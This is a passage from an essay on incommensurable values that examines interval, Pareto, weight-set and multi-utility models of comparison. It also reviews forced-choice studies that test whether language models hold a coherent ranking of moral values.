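Rabinowicz rejects this rule too. The model allows someone to want the trip with the bonus at strength 12 and the trip without it at strength 25, because its intervals specify which strengths are permissible for each option but not which combinations are. It would then be permissible to prefer the worse trip.

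The rule also breaks down with three values. Consider a job and five variations on it, which change the pay, the hours or the location slightly:

| Job | Pay | Hours | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | same | same | same |
| P | worse | same | same |
| H | same | worse | same |
| P+ | worse | same | better |
| H+ | same | worse | better |
| PH+ | worse | worse | better |

Suppose nothing determines whether a small gain in one respect makes up for a small loss in another. Then the original job is not better than PH+, P+ is not better than H, and H+ is not better than P. So in each of these three pairs, the second job's interval must be at least as high as the first's at the low end or the high end. There are only two ends, so this must hold at the same end for at least two of the pairs.

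If the low end serves the first two pairs, then PH+ is at least as high there as the original job, and H is at least as high as P+. But P+ is better than PH+, and the original job is better than H. So at the low end, P+ is above PH+, which is at least as high as the original job, which is above H, which is at least as high as P+. This is a contradiction, and the other combinations lead to similar ones.

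The two ends of an interval work like two scores, and the rule ranks a pair only when both scores rank it the same way. The dimension of a pattern is the smallest number of complete rankings whose points of agreement reproduce it. Rabinowicz reports a general theorem that intervals under the corrected rule can represent any pattern of dimension one or two but none above that. The pattern of the six jobs has dimension three, so these intervals can't represent it. Kaleido lists about eight considerations for a typical action, so a moral scoring system could easily need more than two rankings.

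### Separate scores for each value

A designer could instead keep a score for each value and never add them up. One option is then better than another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. This is Pareto comparison, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Give each career a score for financial security followed by one for artistic fulfilment:

- A = (10, 0)
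- A+ = (10.5, 0)
- B = (0, 10)
- B+ = (0, 10.5)

Pareto comparison reproduces the required pattern exactly, and it handles the six jobs too.

Pareto comparison leaves far too much undecided. If the legal career's score for security in Raz's example rose from 10 to 1,000 and the musical career's score for fulfilment fell from 10 to 0.1, it would still give no verdict. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, so Pareto comparison gives no verdict there either. It would also give no verdict on the doctor who hides a treatable tumour.

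The problem grows with the number of values, because a single opposing score is enough to prevent a ranking. In Kaleido's scores for biking to work, convenience was the only value that counted mainly against biking. Pareto comparison would therefore fail to rank biking above driving, despite the benefits to health and the environment.

Pareto comparison also fails to distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. One bag may hold 3 apples and 4 oranges, and another 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between the bags, while another may find them incommensurable. For both shoppers, neither bag is better in both respects.

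Ruling out options that another option beats on one count and at least matches on the rest is still useful as a first filter. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, recording deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. Their curves show which policies can be dropped this way, leaving policymakers to choose among the others.

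### Several weightings at once

A single weighting ranks every pair, and Pareto comparison ranks very few. A set of weights can fall anywhere in between. Suppose that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on financial security is acceptable, with the remainder on artistic fulfilment. At a weight *w*, a career that scores *x* for security and *y* for fulfilment gets the total

T = *w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × *y*.

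One career is better than another only if its total is higher at every weight in the set. Two careers are equally good if their totals are equal at every weight.

| Career | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A+ | 4.2 | 5.25 | 6.3 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B+ | 6.3 | 5.25 | 4.2 |

At every weight, A+ scores higher than A and B+ scores higher than B. At 0.4 both musical careers score higher than both legal ones, and at 0.6 the reverse is true, so every comparison between the professions is incommensurable. Checking the two end weights is enough because each total changes linearly between them.

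Under this rule, unlike Pareto comparison, a large enough gain in one value can outrank a loss in another. The legal career wins at every weight if its security score exceeds 15, because it then beats the musical career's total of 6 even at 0.4, the weight least favourable to law. If its security score is below about 6.7, the musical career wins at every weight. Between those scores there is no winner, whereas with a single weight of 0.5 the winner would switch at exactly 10. The doctor's lie has 0.9 against it for honesty and 0.1 in its favour for kindness, so it comes out wrong at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

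The width of the set determines how often the system gives a verdict. If the set contains only 0.5, the rule ranks options by a single total. If it contains every weight strictly between 0 and 1, the rule gives the same verdicts as Pareto comparison.

Giving the user only each career's lowest and highest total across all the weights would be a mistake, as the table shows. A and B both range from 4 to 6, and A+ ranges from 4.2 to 6.3, so A+ looks slightly better than B. The ranges don't show that the legal careers get their highest totals at the weights where the musical careers get their lowest. In a sequel with the same main title, Rabinowicz (2011) calls interval models too "atomistic" for this reason, since they treat each option separately.

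A range for the difference between two options keeps information that separate ranges for each option leave out. A+ minus B runs from −1.8 to 2.3, so neither is better. A+ minus A runs from 0.2 to 0.3, so A+ is better, even though the two careers' own ranges overlap heavily. Chang used intervals for pairs of options in this way in a 2002 book.

Sets of weights share a weakness with Gert's intervals in that almost no two options come out equal. With two values and more than one acceptable weight, two options tie at every weight only if they have identical scores on both values. On Chang's view, coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate could be equally enjoyable, but with sets of weights they would count as incommensurable if enjoyment depends on several qualities with no fixed exchange rate.

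### When a set of scorings exists

A single scoring can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. If a ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, a set of scorings can still represent it, provided the ranking is transitive and every option is at least as good as itself. The set has one scoring for each option *z*, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as *z* and 0 to the rest. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when *x* scores at least as high as *y* on every scoring in the set.

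To see why, suppose that *x* is at least as good as *y*. By transitivity, *x* is at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as, so no scoring gives 0 to *x* and 1 to *y*. Now suppose that *x* is not at least as good as *y*. The scoring created from *y* gives 1 to *y* and 0 to *x*. So numbers can represent a ranking with gaps, as long as we use enough scorings and count *x* as at least as good as *y* only when every scoring gives *x* at least as high a number.

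Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, discusses the best-known theorem for lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved it in 2004. Under their conditions there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E(*p*, *u*) ≥ E(*q*, *u*) for every *u* in U.

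Here E(*p*, *u*) is the average utility that *u* gives to the outcomes of *p*, weighted by their probabilities.

Some functions in the set may give the same average to two lotteries even though one of them is better. In the careers example, if the weight on financial security falls to 0, A and A+ both have a total of 0. A system that maximised this total alone might then choose A, the legal career without the raise, even when A+ was available. Evren found conditions under which a set exists with no such functions. The main one is that a strict preference must still hold after any sufficiently small change to either lottery. Maximising any one function in such a set never selects a lottery that is worse than another available one.

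Evren also recalls Robert Aumann's 1962 idea of a single function that gives the better of two lotteries a higher number whenever one is better, but may also give a lottery a higher number when it is not better. The weight of 0.5 works like this for the four careers. It correctly puts A+ above A and B+ above B, but it also puts A+ above B, although A+ is not better than B. A single total can therefore be safe for picking an option but wrong about how the options compare.

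These theorems concern scorings of whole options and do not guarantee that a suitable set of weights exists. No sum of separate scores matched the customer's ranking of sales pitches. Adding more weightings would not help, because the ranking covers every pair of pitches, so each weighting would have to reproduce all of it on its own.

### An ensemble of reward models

In machine learning, a reward model scores each possible action or answer, and a system learns to prefer those with high scores. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* proposes an ensemble, or group, of reward models that each use slightly different weights for the same objectives. Most ensembles average their members' scores or take a vote, but Wang's would require unanimity. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model gives two options the same score, the agent is indifferent between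 them. If different models score different options highest, the agent classifies the choice as hard.

The table of careers is a small, three-model version of this ensemble. Wang argues that it would pass the small-improvement test, because a slight raise is not enough to change every model's choice.

Engineers use sets of weights in robust optimisation to find a choice that performs acceptably whatever the true weights are. Wang points out that this method assumes a correct weighting that nobody knows, whereas the ensemble assumes that no single weighting is correct. More data can therefore justify narrowing the set in robust optimisation but not in the ensemble.

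Wang did not build the ensemble or test whether it is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* leaves open which weights the models should use.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives a method for learning an ensemble of reward functions from data. For each pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of human annotators who prefer it. The paper proves that even a small ensemble can represent a varied population accurately, and introduces a training procedure that improved the match in experiments.

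This goal differs from Wang's. A split among annotators may mean that both preferences are reasonable, but it may also mean that 30% of them misread an answer. Under a unanimity rule, a few careless annotators could cause an easy choice to be classed as hard. Conversely, annotators who all think that neither answer is better might choose the same one for a trivial reason, such as its length.

Training data can hide incommensurability in another way, because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when someone has to choose between options they find incomparable, the system that learns from their choices will treat them as irrational. The person may choose at random and pick differently the next time, and a learner that assumes complete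 preferences can only treat this inconsistency as error.

### Parity as permission

Gert's idea that one option is better than another when we are required to prefer it can be kept even though intervals fail. Rabinowicz replaces the intervals with a set of permissible preference orderings, each covering all the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. If careers in law and music are on a par, two people who know both careers fully can prefer different ones without either making a mistake.

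The sequel connects this to weights. Each person's preference takes everything into account but relies on a weighting that is "justifiable, but is not uniquely justifiable".

Incomparability is the opposite case, in which it is a mistake to prefer either option and also a mistake to be indifferent. A permissible ordering may have gaps, and two options are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them. Rabinowicz finds clear examples only between things of different types, such as a person and a state of affairs. A possible example among real choices is a parent who must decide which of two children to save, where preferring either child seems as wrong as being indifferent. But he wonders whether the prohibition there is moral rather than rational.

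Boot argued that parity and incomparability have the same practical consequences, but on this account they still differ in the attitudes they permit. A musician who turned down a legal career on a par with music is permitted to prefer music, whereas a parent facing incomparable options must choose without a preference.

A set of weights can represent parity in this sense but not incomparability, because every weight gives every pair a ranking or a tie. It can also represent a relation missing from the usual list, in which one option is at least as good as another but neither better nor equally good. For example, if the legal career scores exactly 15 for security, it ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and scores higher at every other weight in the set. It is then permissible to prefer the legal career or be indifferent, but not to prefer B. Rabinowicz counts 15 possible relations between two options,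 one for each combination of permissible attitudes.

Chang does not accept that judgments of value are judgments about which preferences are permissible. Rabinowicz objects to Chang's own model, in which a set contains several legitimate ways of evaluating the options. If law and music are on a par, neither is better, so an evaluation that ranks law as better is false, and it is hard to see how a false evaluation could be legitimate. Preferring law involves no such error, because someone can prefer law without judging it better. Rabinowicz admits that his own account also has a weakness. It makes the transitivity of "better" depend on the transitivity of permissible preferences, although many people think that "better" is transitive by definition and that transitivity is only a reasonable requirement on preferences.

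Dorr and colleagues, who argue that every comparative in natural language allows a complete ranking, would object that "ranked higher in every permissible ordering" is not what "better" means. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) are willing to treat their "better" as a technical term if necessary. They also imagine a society where social standing depends only on descent, and parents rank above their children. Two unrelated people would have neither equal nor unequal standing, so an ordinary language could have a comparative that leaves some pairs unranked.

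### How close an option comes to winning

Incommensurability, as defined so far, has no degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this misses something. They find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri, whom the film *Amadeus* portrays as mediocre. They measure how close one item comes to being better than another by the share of permissible orderings that rank it higher. If almost all of them do, it is "almost better".

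For the careers, suppose that the acceptable weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. A+ beats B when 10.5 × *w* is greater than 10 × (1 − *w*), which means at any weight above about 0.488. That is 56% of the set. Larger raises increase the share:

| Legal career's score for security | Share of weights at which it beats B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 10.5 | 56% |
| 12 | 73% |
| 14 | 92% |
| above 15 | 100% |

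This gives a reply to one of Broome's arguments for vagueness. Broome thought that if hard comparisons were definite cases of "neither better nor equal", a higher salary would bring the legal career no closer to being better. In this model a higher salary does bring it closer, although the original legal career and the one that scores 14 are both definitely not better than the musical career.

Being almost better is not transitive, as four options and three permissible orderings can show:

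| Rank | First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3rd | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4th | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3, yet all three rank 1 above 4. With more options, Hájek and Rabinowicz can make the majority at each step as large as they like. They use the result to explain why a series of apparent improvements can end in something worse, a problem Parfit raised about ever larger populations of people with ever poorer lives.

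Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, ask how someone should choose when one option is almost better than another. It seems plausible that one ought to choose an option if all permissible orderings but one favour it, but in their example a person who does this at each step goes from option 1 to 2, then to 3 and then to 4, which is worse than option 1 on every ordering. A system that always chose the option favoured by a high share of orderings could make the same series of exchanges.

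The share of weights at which an option wins is also a single number, and using it to decide can amount to using a single total. When there are only two values and the weights are evenly spread, an option wins at more than half of the weights exactly when it wins at the middle one. A system that chose whichever career had a share above 50% would therefore make the same choices as one that used only a weight of 0.5.

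The share also depends on what we spread evenly. Instead of the weights, we could use the exchange rate between security and fulfilment, which is the security weight divided by the fulfilment weight. The same set of weights gives rates from about 0.67 to 1.5. If we spread these rates evenly, A+ beats B at 66% of them, compared with 56% when we spread the weights evenly. A's share rises from 50% to 60%. Nothing about the careers makes either way of counting the correct one.

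Hájek and Rabinowicz anticipate part of this objection. They let some orderings count for more than others, and choose how much each counts by working backwards from judgments about the options. They say that only the features shared by all acceptable ways of counting matter, not the exact numbers. For example, A+ beats B at every weight at which A does, and at some others, so A+ is closer than A to being better than B under either way of counting. A system that reported the share as 56% would be falsely precise, but it could safely tell users that the raise had brought A closer to being better than B.

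### Exact limits and who sets them

The limits of the set, 0.4 and 0.6, are as exact as a single weight would be. A legal career that scores 15 for security is not better than B, but one that scores 15.01 is. Someone who doubted that one cent could make the legal career better can raise the same doubt about the extra 0.01.

Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that the set itself can be vague, so that it is indefinite whether some orderings are permissible. Some legal careers would then be borderline cases between "incommensurable with B" and "better than B". This reply is reasonable, but it means that we still need a theory of vagueness even if we use a set of weights. Their model also doesn't decide between the theories. They acknowledge that someone who explains hard comparisons by vagueness could use the same set, treating its members as ways of making "better" precise.

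An error in the limits usually does less harm than an error in a single weight. If the right limits were 0.39 and 0.61, the legal career would need a score above about 15.6 instead of 15. A system that used the wrong limits would give a verdict on careers scoring between 15 and 15.6 when it should give none, but it would not reverse a correct verdict. A system that used a single weight of 0.5 when the right one was 0.49 would rank the wrong career first in some cases.

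Somebody also has to choose the limits, and the choice affects every verdict. Clear cases can help narrow them. Suppose people are confident that a legal career scoring 16 for security is better than B. That rules out every weight below about 0.385, because the musical career would score higher at those weights. Suppose they are also confident that a legal career scoring 14 is not better than B. Then the set must include at least one weight of 0.417 or less. Together, these judgments only narrow the lower limit to somewhere from 0.385 to 0.417.

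This procedure derives the weights from verdicts, as the Kaleido team did when it recalibrated its totals against human labels. The weights therefore cannot be evidence for those verdicts. They can extend the verdicts to new cases if the same exchange rates apply there, but Chang's example of the emergency-room doctor gives reason to doubt that they do. A team with no clear cases for a new kind of choice can still pick limits on the weights, but a wide set of weights will rarely give a verdict, and a narrow one will depend on the team's own view of how much each value matters.

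## What forced choices show about moral rankings in language models

A designer who doesn't want to set limits on the weights could look for a ranking in a language model's own choices. Researchers usually make the model choose between two options at a time, then fit a score to each option. Using this method, one team found that large models have a single coherent scale of values, but others found moral choices that no single scale can explain.

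### How choices become scores

In a typical set-up, the model reads two short descriptions labelled A and B and may answer only "A" or "B". Researchers ask about each pair many times, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model chooses each one.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the theory behind this method to Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. In Thurstone's model, the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². Whichever option has the higher value on the day wins. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, then

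P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is simpler and gives each option one score *s*:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x))).

Suppose a model prefers the gentle truth about the wedding speech to the lie 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the truth scores about 0.4 more than the lie. If the model also prefers the lie to a change of subject 73% of the time, the lie scores about 1 more than the change of subject. The gaps add up to 1.4, so the model should prefer the truth to the change of subject about 80% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, no scores match all three percentages, and the fitting procedure returns the scores that come closest to matching them.

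The gaps between scores derived from forced choices measure how consistently a model picks one option over another, which is different from how much better that option is. If a model always picked $1,001 over $1,000, the scores for the two sums would be extremely far apart, although the difference is trivial. Such scores therefore don't provide a common unit for honesty and kindness.

### What a forced choice leaves out

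*AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a person who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The person may simply prefer Lisbon, may find the two cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, or may find the choice hard at first and then talk themselves into preferring Lisbon. The record of the choice is the same in each case, and a system trained on it will give Lisbon the higher score.

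Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem. If someone picks Lisbon half the time, the two cities will get equal fitted scores whether the person is indifferent, unsure or facing incommensurable options. If someone always breaks such deadlocks by taking the cheaper city, the scores will show a firm preference. The paper also notes that economic studies of language models' choices assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

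Some teams lose further information when a model or person declines to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each answer that couldn't be read as a choice as half a vote for each option, so a refusal looks like a tie. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) discarded such answers in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They also dropped people's "neither funnier" ratings when they used a collection of rated joke pairs to build the table of human preferences.

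The same criticism applies to the human choices that developers use to train models. Benavoli and colleagues' proof that such choices make a rational person look irrational assumes that she cares about two things and has no fixed exchange rate between them. Each time she has to choose, she uses a weight that varies a little around a typical value.

Raz's lawyer and clarinettist show the effect. Suppose the weight on financial security varies around 0.5 and usually stays between 0.4 and 0.6. With the scores used earlier for the careers, she would choose as follows:

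| Choice | How often |
|---|---|
| Higher-paid legal career over the original legal career | Practically always |
| Original legal career over the musical career | 50% |
| Higher-paid legal career over the musical career | 60% |

The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these figures. It gives the original legal and musical careers equal scores because each was chosen 50% of the time. The higher-paid legal career almost always beats the original legal career, so the model predicts that it will almost always beat the musical career too. The model can only treat the difference between that prediction and the observed 60% as error. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start".

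Thurstone's model is more flexible because each option can have its own variance. If the musical career has a very large variance, the model can match all the figures in the table. But a musical career with a few extra concerts should almost always beat the original, and the large variance makes that impossible. The interval scores failed on the same four careers.

Forced choices can sometimes show that one score per option isn't enough, but they can't show why. Someone comparing two jars of sweets could produce the same pattern of choices even though the jars can be ranked, because an extra sweet settles the choice only between otherwise identical jars.

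### A test with seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. It used seven principles from a theory in moral psychology: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. Models read pairs of one-sentence stories, each describing a violation of one principle, and had to say which violation was morally worse. In one story a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

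The team sorted the stories into six groups by severity. Seven principles make 21 pairs in each group, and the team showed every pair in both orders, so each model faced 12 sets of 21 choices.

The team didn't have to repeat any question. A language model writes by giving each possible next piece of text a probability, so the researchers read off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly. They then applied three tests to each set:

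- **Single ranking:** some order of the seven principles exists in which the higher violation of every pair has a probability of at least 50%.
- **Decisive ranking:** the same, but with a probability of at least 90%.
- **Mixture of rankings:** the probabilities match those of someone who draws one ranking at random for each choice. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, and the team checked whether any combination of them gave the right figures.

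| Model | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

A model that answered at random would almost never pass the first test, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking. A set fails if it contains even one cycle, in which the model chooses one violation as worse than a second, the second as worse than a third, and the third as worse than the first. Wasson and colleagues list all 39 cycles they found among the 2,100 groups of three principles they tested. That is just under 2% of the groups, compared with 25% for random answers. The models' choices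 were therefore mostly orderly, even in many of the sets that failed.

The mixture test bears on the fitted scores because Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are both special cases of a mixture of rankings. Neither could exactly reproduce the choices in the 47 sets that failed. But the test makes almost no allowance for small deviations, so a scale that failed it might still predict most choices well.

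#### Reversing the order

Presentation order caused more trouble than the cycles did. When the team swapped the two stories in every pair, the ranking or the list of cycles changed in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but it gave the same result in only three of its six groups.

In one group, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst offender. When the team reversed the order of the same scenarios, Grok ranked a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman as the worst, and the driver fell to second from last.

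The position of the options alone could even produce a consistent ranking. If a researcher took every pair from one list and always showed the earlier item first, a model that always answered "1" would fit a single ranking perfectly. Swapping the options would reverse that ranking. Wasson and colleagues accept that passing their tests doesn't show that a model weighs moral principles, and claim only that a model that ranks the principles would have to pass.

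#### What averaging produced

When the team averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini had failed the mixture test on every individual set. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets' rankings, and for GPT-5.2 it matched only those from one severity group.

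Wasson and colleagues call this tidy result an artefact. Averaging the two orders is reasonable if the model has a steady ranking and a bias towards one position, because the bias cancels out. An average over six groups of different stories is harder to interpret. A user who asks about one case, with the options in one order, may get a verdict that doesn't match the average ranking. The agreement on physical care and loyalty may also come from the stories, since human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every group.

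The team took every answer from the first word the model would have written, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in all five models. The results therefore concern the models' immediate responses, and models can reach different conclusions when they reason first.

Rankings can also shift because the situation changes, which is a better reason than word order. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, put nine models through 3,302 dilemmas that grew worse over five steps. In their illustration, someone short of money finds a wallet, a stranger claims it, and the stranger then pulls a knife. The models' preference for some values grew or shrank over the steps. Gemini's preference for fairness, for example, rose from 0.026 to 0.182 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Wu and colleagues interpret these shifts as reliance on local rules of thumb instead of stable principles. But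 the knife, unlike a swap in the order of two stories, changes what is at stake, so someone with perfectly stable principles could give honesty less weight once it appears.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model's choices may look inconsistent because they combine several rankings that are each consistent. Majority votes can produce the same effect, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's example of three orderings.

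They tested seven models with publicly available weights on four tasks, each with 50 items. In the two tasks with no agreed right answer, the models chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The car cases came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented the options in both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

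The first step was a test of any single scale with the same kind of noise for every option. Under such a scale, if *x* beats *y* at least half the time and *y* beats *z* at least half the time, then

P(x over z) ≥ max( P(x over y), P(y over z) ).

The choices between careers violate this condition. The higher-paid legal career almost always beats the original one, which beats the musical career half the time, but the higher-paid one beats the musical career only 60% of the time. In the experiment, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

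The team measured the average size of these violations and compared it with the average in 1,000 sets of choices simulated from the best-fitting single scale. Nearly every model on every task showed larger violations than the simulations. The excess remained when the team looked at one wording and one order at a time, so the order effects Wasson and colleagues found do not explain it.

#### How many rankings

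The second step was to fit several Bradley–Terry scales at once:

P(x over y) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(s(k,y) − s(k,x))) ].

Each *k* is one scale, and π(k) is the share of choices that come from it. The term α(k) is the chance that the language model chooses at random, which the team included because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or report picking at random. The statistical model allowed up to five scales. The team then calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one scale accounts for every choice and 2 if two scales each account for half.

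| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

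The asterisks mark estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly. Estimates close to 5 are also uncertain because they are near the maximum the model allowed. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

Human choices in the Moral Machine gave a figure of 2.57. The largest human ranking, with 59% of the choices, spared children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, spared law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the largest human one. Several rankings in the human data can just mean that different people disagree. Chawla and colleagues think something similar happens inside a model, because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts".

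The factual tasks are a problem for this reading. Denver has one population, yet DeepSeek-R1 put it third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and apply the idea of plural values only to the other two tasks. But we can't draw that distinction from the fitting method. We have to know that questions about population have right answers and assume that moral questions don't.

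The number of rankings isn't a reliable sign of incommensurability either. The average across the seven models is 2.8 rankings for the Moral Machine, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for the populations of American cities and 2.0 for jokes. If more rankings meant that options were incommensurable, city populations would be harder to compare than jokes, even though humour is a good example of plural values.

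Cross-validation shows that the extra scales don't just reflect overfitting. The team hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest, and in most cases several scales predicted at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, so it can't be used to distinguish moral disagreement from factual confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like several rankings, as they might with the jars of sweets, and that nobody has independently checked what the rankings represent.

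A fitted mixture and a set of weights both contain several complete rankings. The set is supposed to contain only acceptable rankings, but the mixture contains whichever ones best reproduce the choices, so some of them may be mistaken. A ranking that puts Denver third is a mistake, and a ranking of moral verdicts might be one too.

### The case for a single scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the same kind of forced choice and concluded that large models do have a coherent scale of values. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and fitted a Thurstone model to the choices of 23 language models. The fitted scores predicted the choices of more capable models better. Among random groups of three outcomes, the share with cyclic preferences fell below 1% for the largest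 models.

Other results suggest that the distances between the scores are also meaningful. The score of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was close to the average score of its possible results, and closer in larger models. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

The team then calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They had a model choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and worked out how many lives in one equalled one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. A model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The ten-to-one figure depends on the assumption that one scale covers every comparison, and forced choices produce a number whether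 or not that assumption is true.

The evidence for completeness is weaker still. Mazeika and colleagues recognise that an agent might leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to do so. As a proxy for completeness, they measured how decisively each model chose. But someone indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and would look completely indecisive, while someone who finds many pairs incommensurable and settles them by a fixed habit would look very decisive. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) still uses this kind of measure. It fits a Thurstone model to 12,500 comparisons and reports a decisiveness score to measure how coherent a model's preferences are.

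#### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models rank outcomes on a single scale, using a method related to the small-improvement argument. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. After checking the versions with human reviewers and another language model, they kept 100 sets, each containing an original outcome and its six variants. They compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes. If a model has a stable scale, it should never choose an outcome less often after that outcome improves.

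On average, the win rate rose without a dip in only 59.5% of the comparisons. This share ranged from 10% for a model without the usual instruction training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they preferred the better one 97% of the time. The quality of the version also helped to predict new choices in 95% of the sets. So a fitted scale can predict a model's choices well even when the model picks A over B and then B over an improved A.

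Larger models did not do better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54% and the full GPT-5.4 only 41%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, which suggests that Wasson and colleagues might have found more order if they had turned reasoning on. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

Ajayi and colleagues call the reversals incoherent. That is right if the first choice expressed a preference. If A and B are incommensurable and the model picked A arbitrarily, it may pick B the next time without contradicting itself, even if A has improved slightly. The reversals were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and least common for outcomes about human and animal lives, which roughly matches where one might expect comparisons to be hardest and easiest. Ajayi and colleagues suggest instead that the models reproduce disagreements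 in their training text. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They also used a setting at which a model always gives its most probable answer, so a very slight leaning would look like a firm preference.

#### What the disagreement turns on

The number of cycles is not the main issue. In Wasson and colleagues' list, GPT-5.2 has two cycles among 420 groups of three principles, or about 0.5%. Mazeika and colleagues also reported a rate below 1% for their largest models, although they used different questions.

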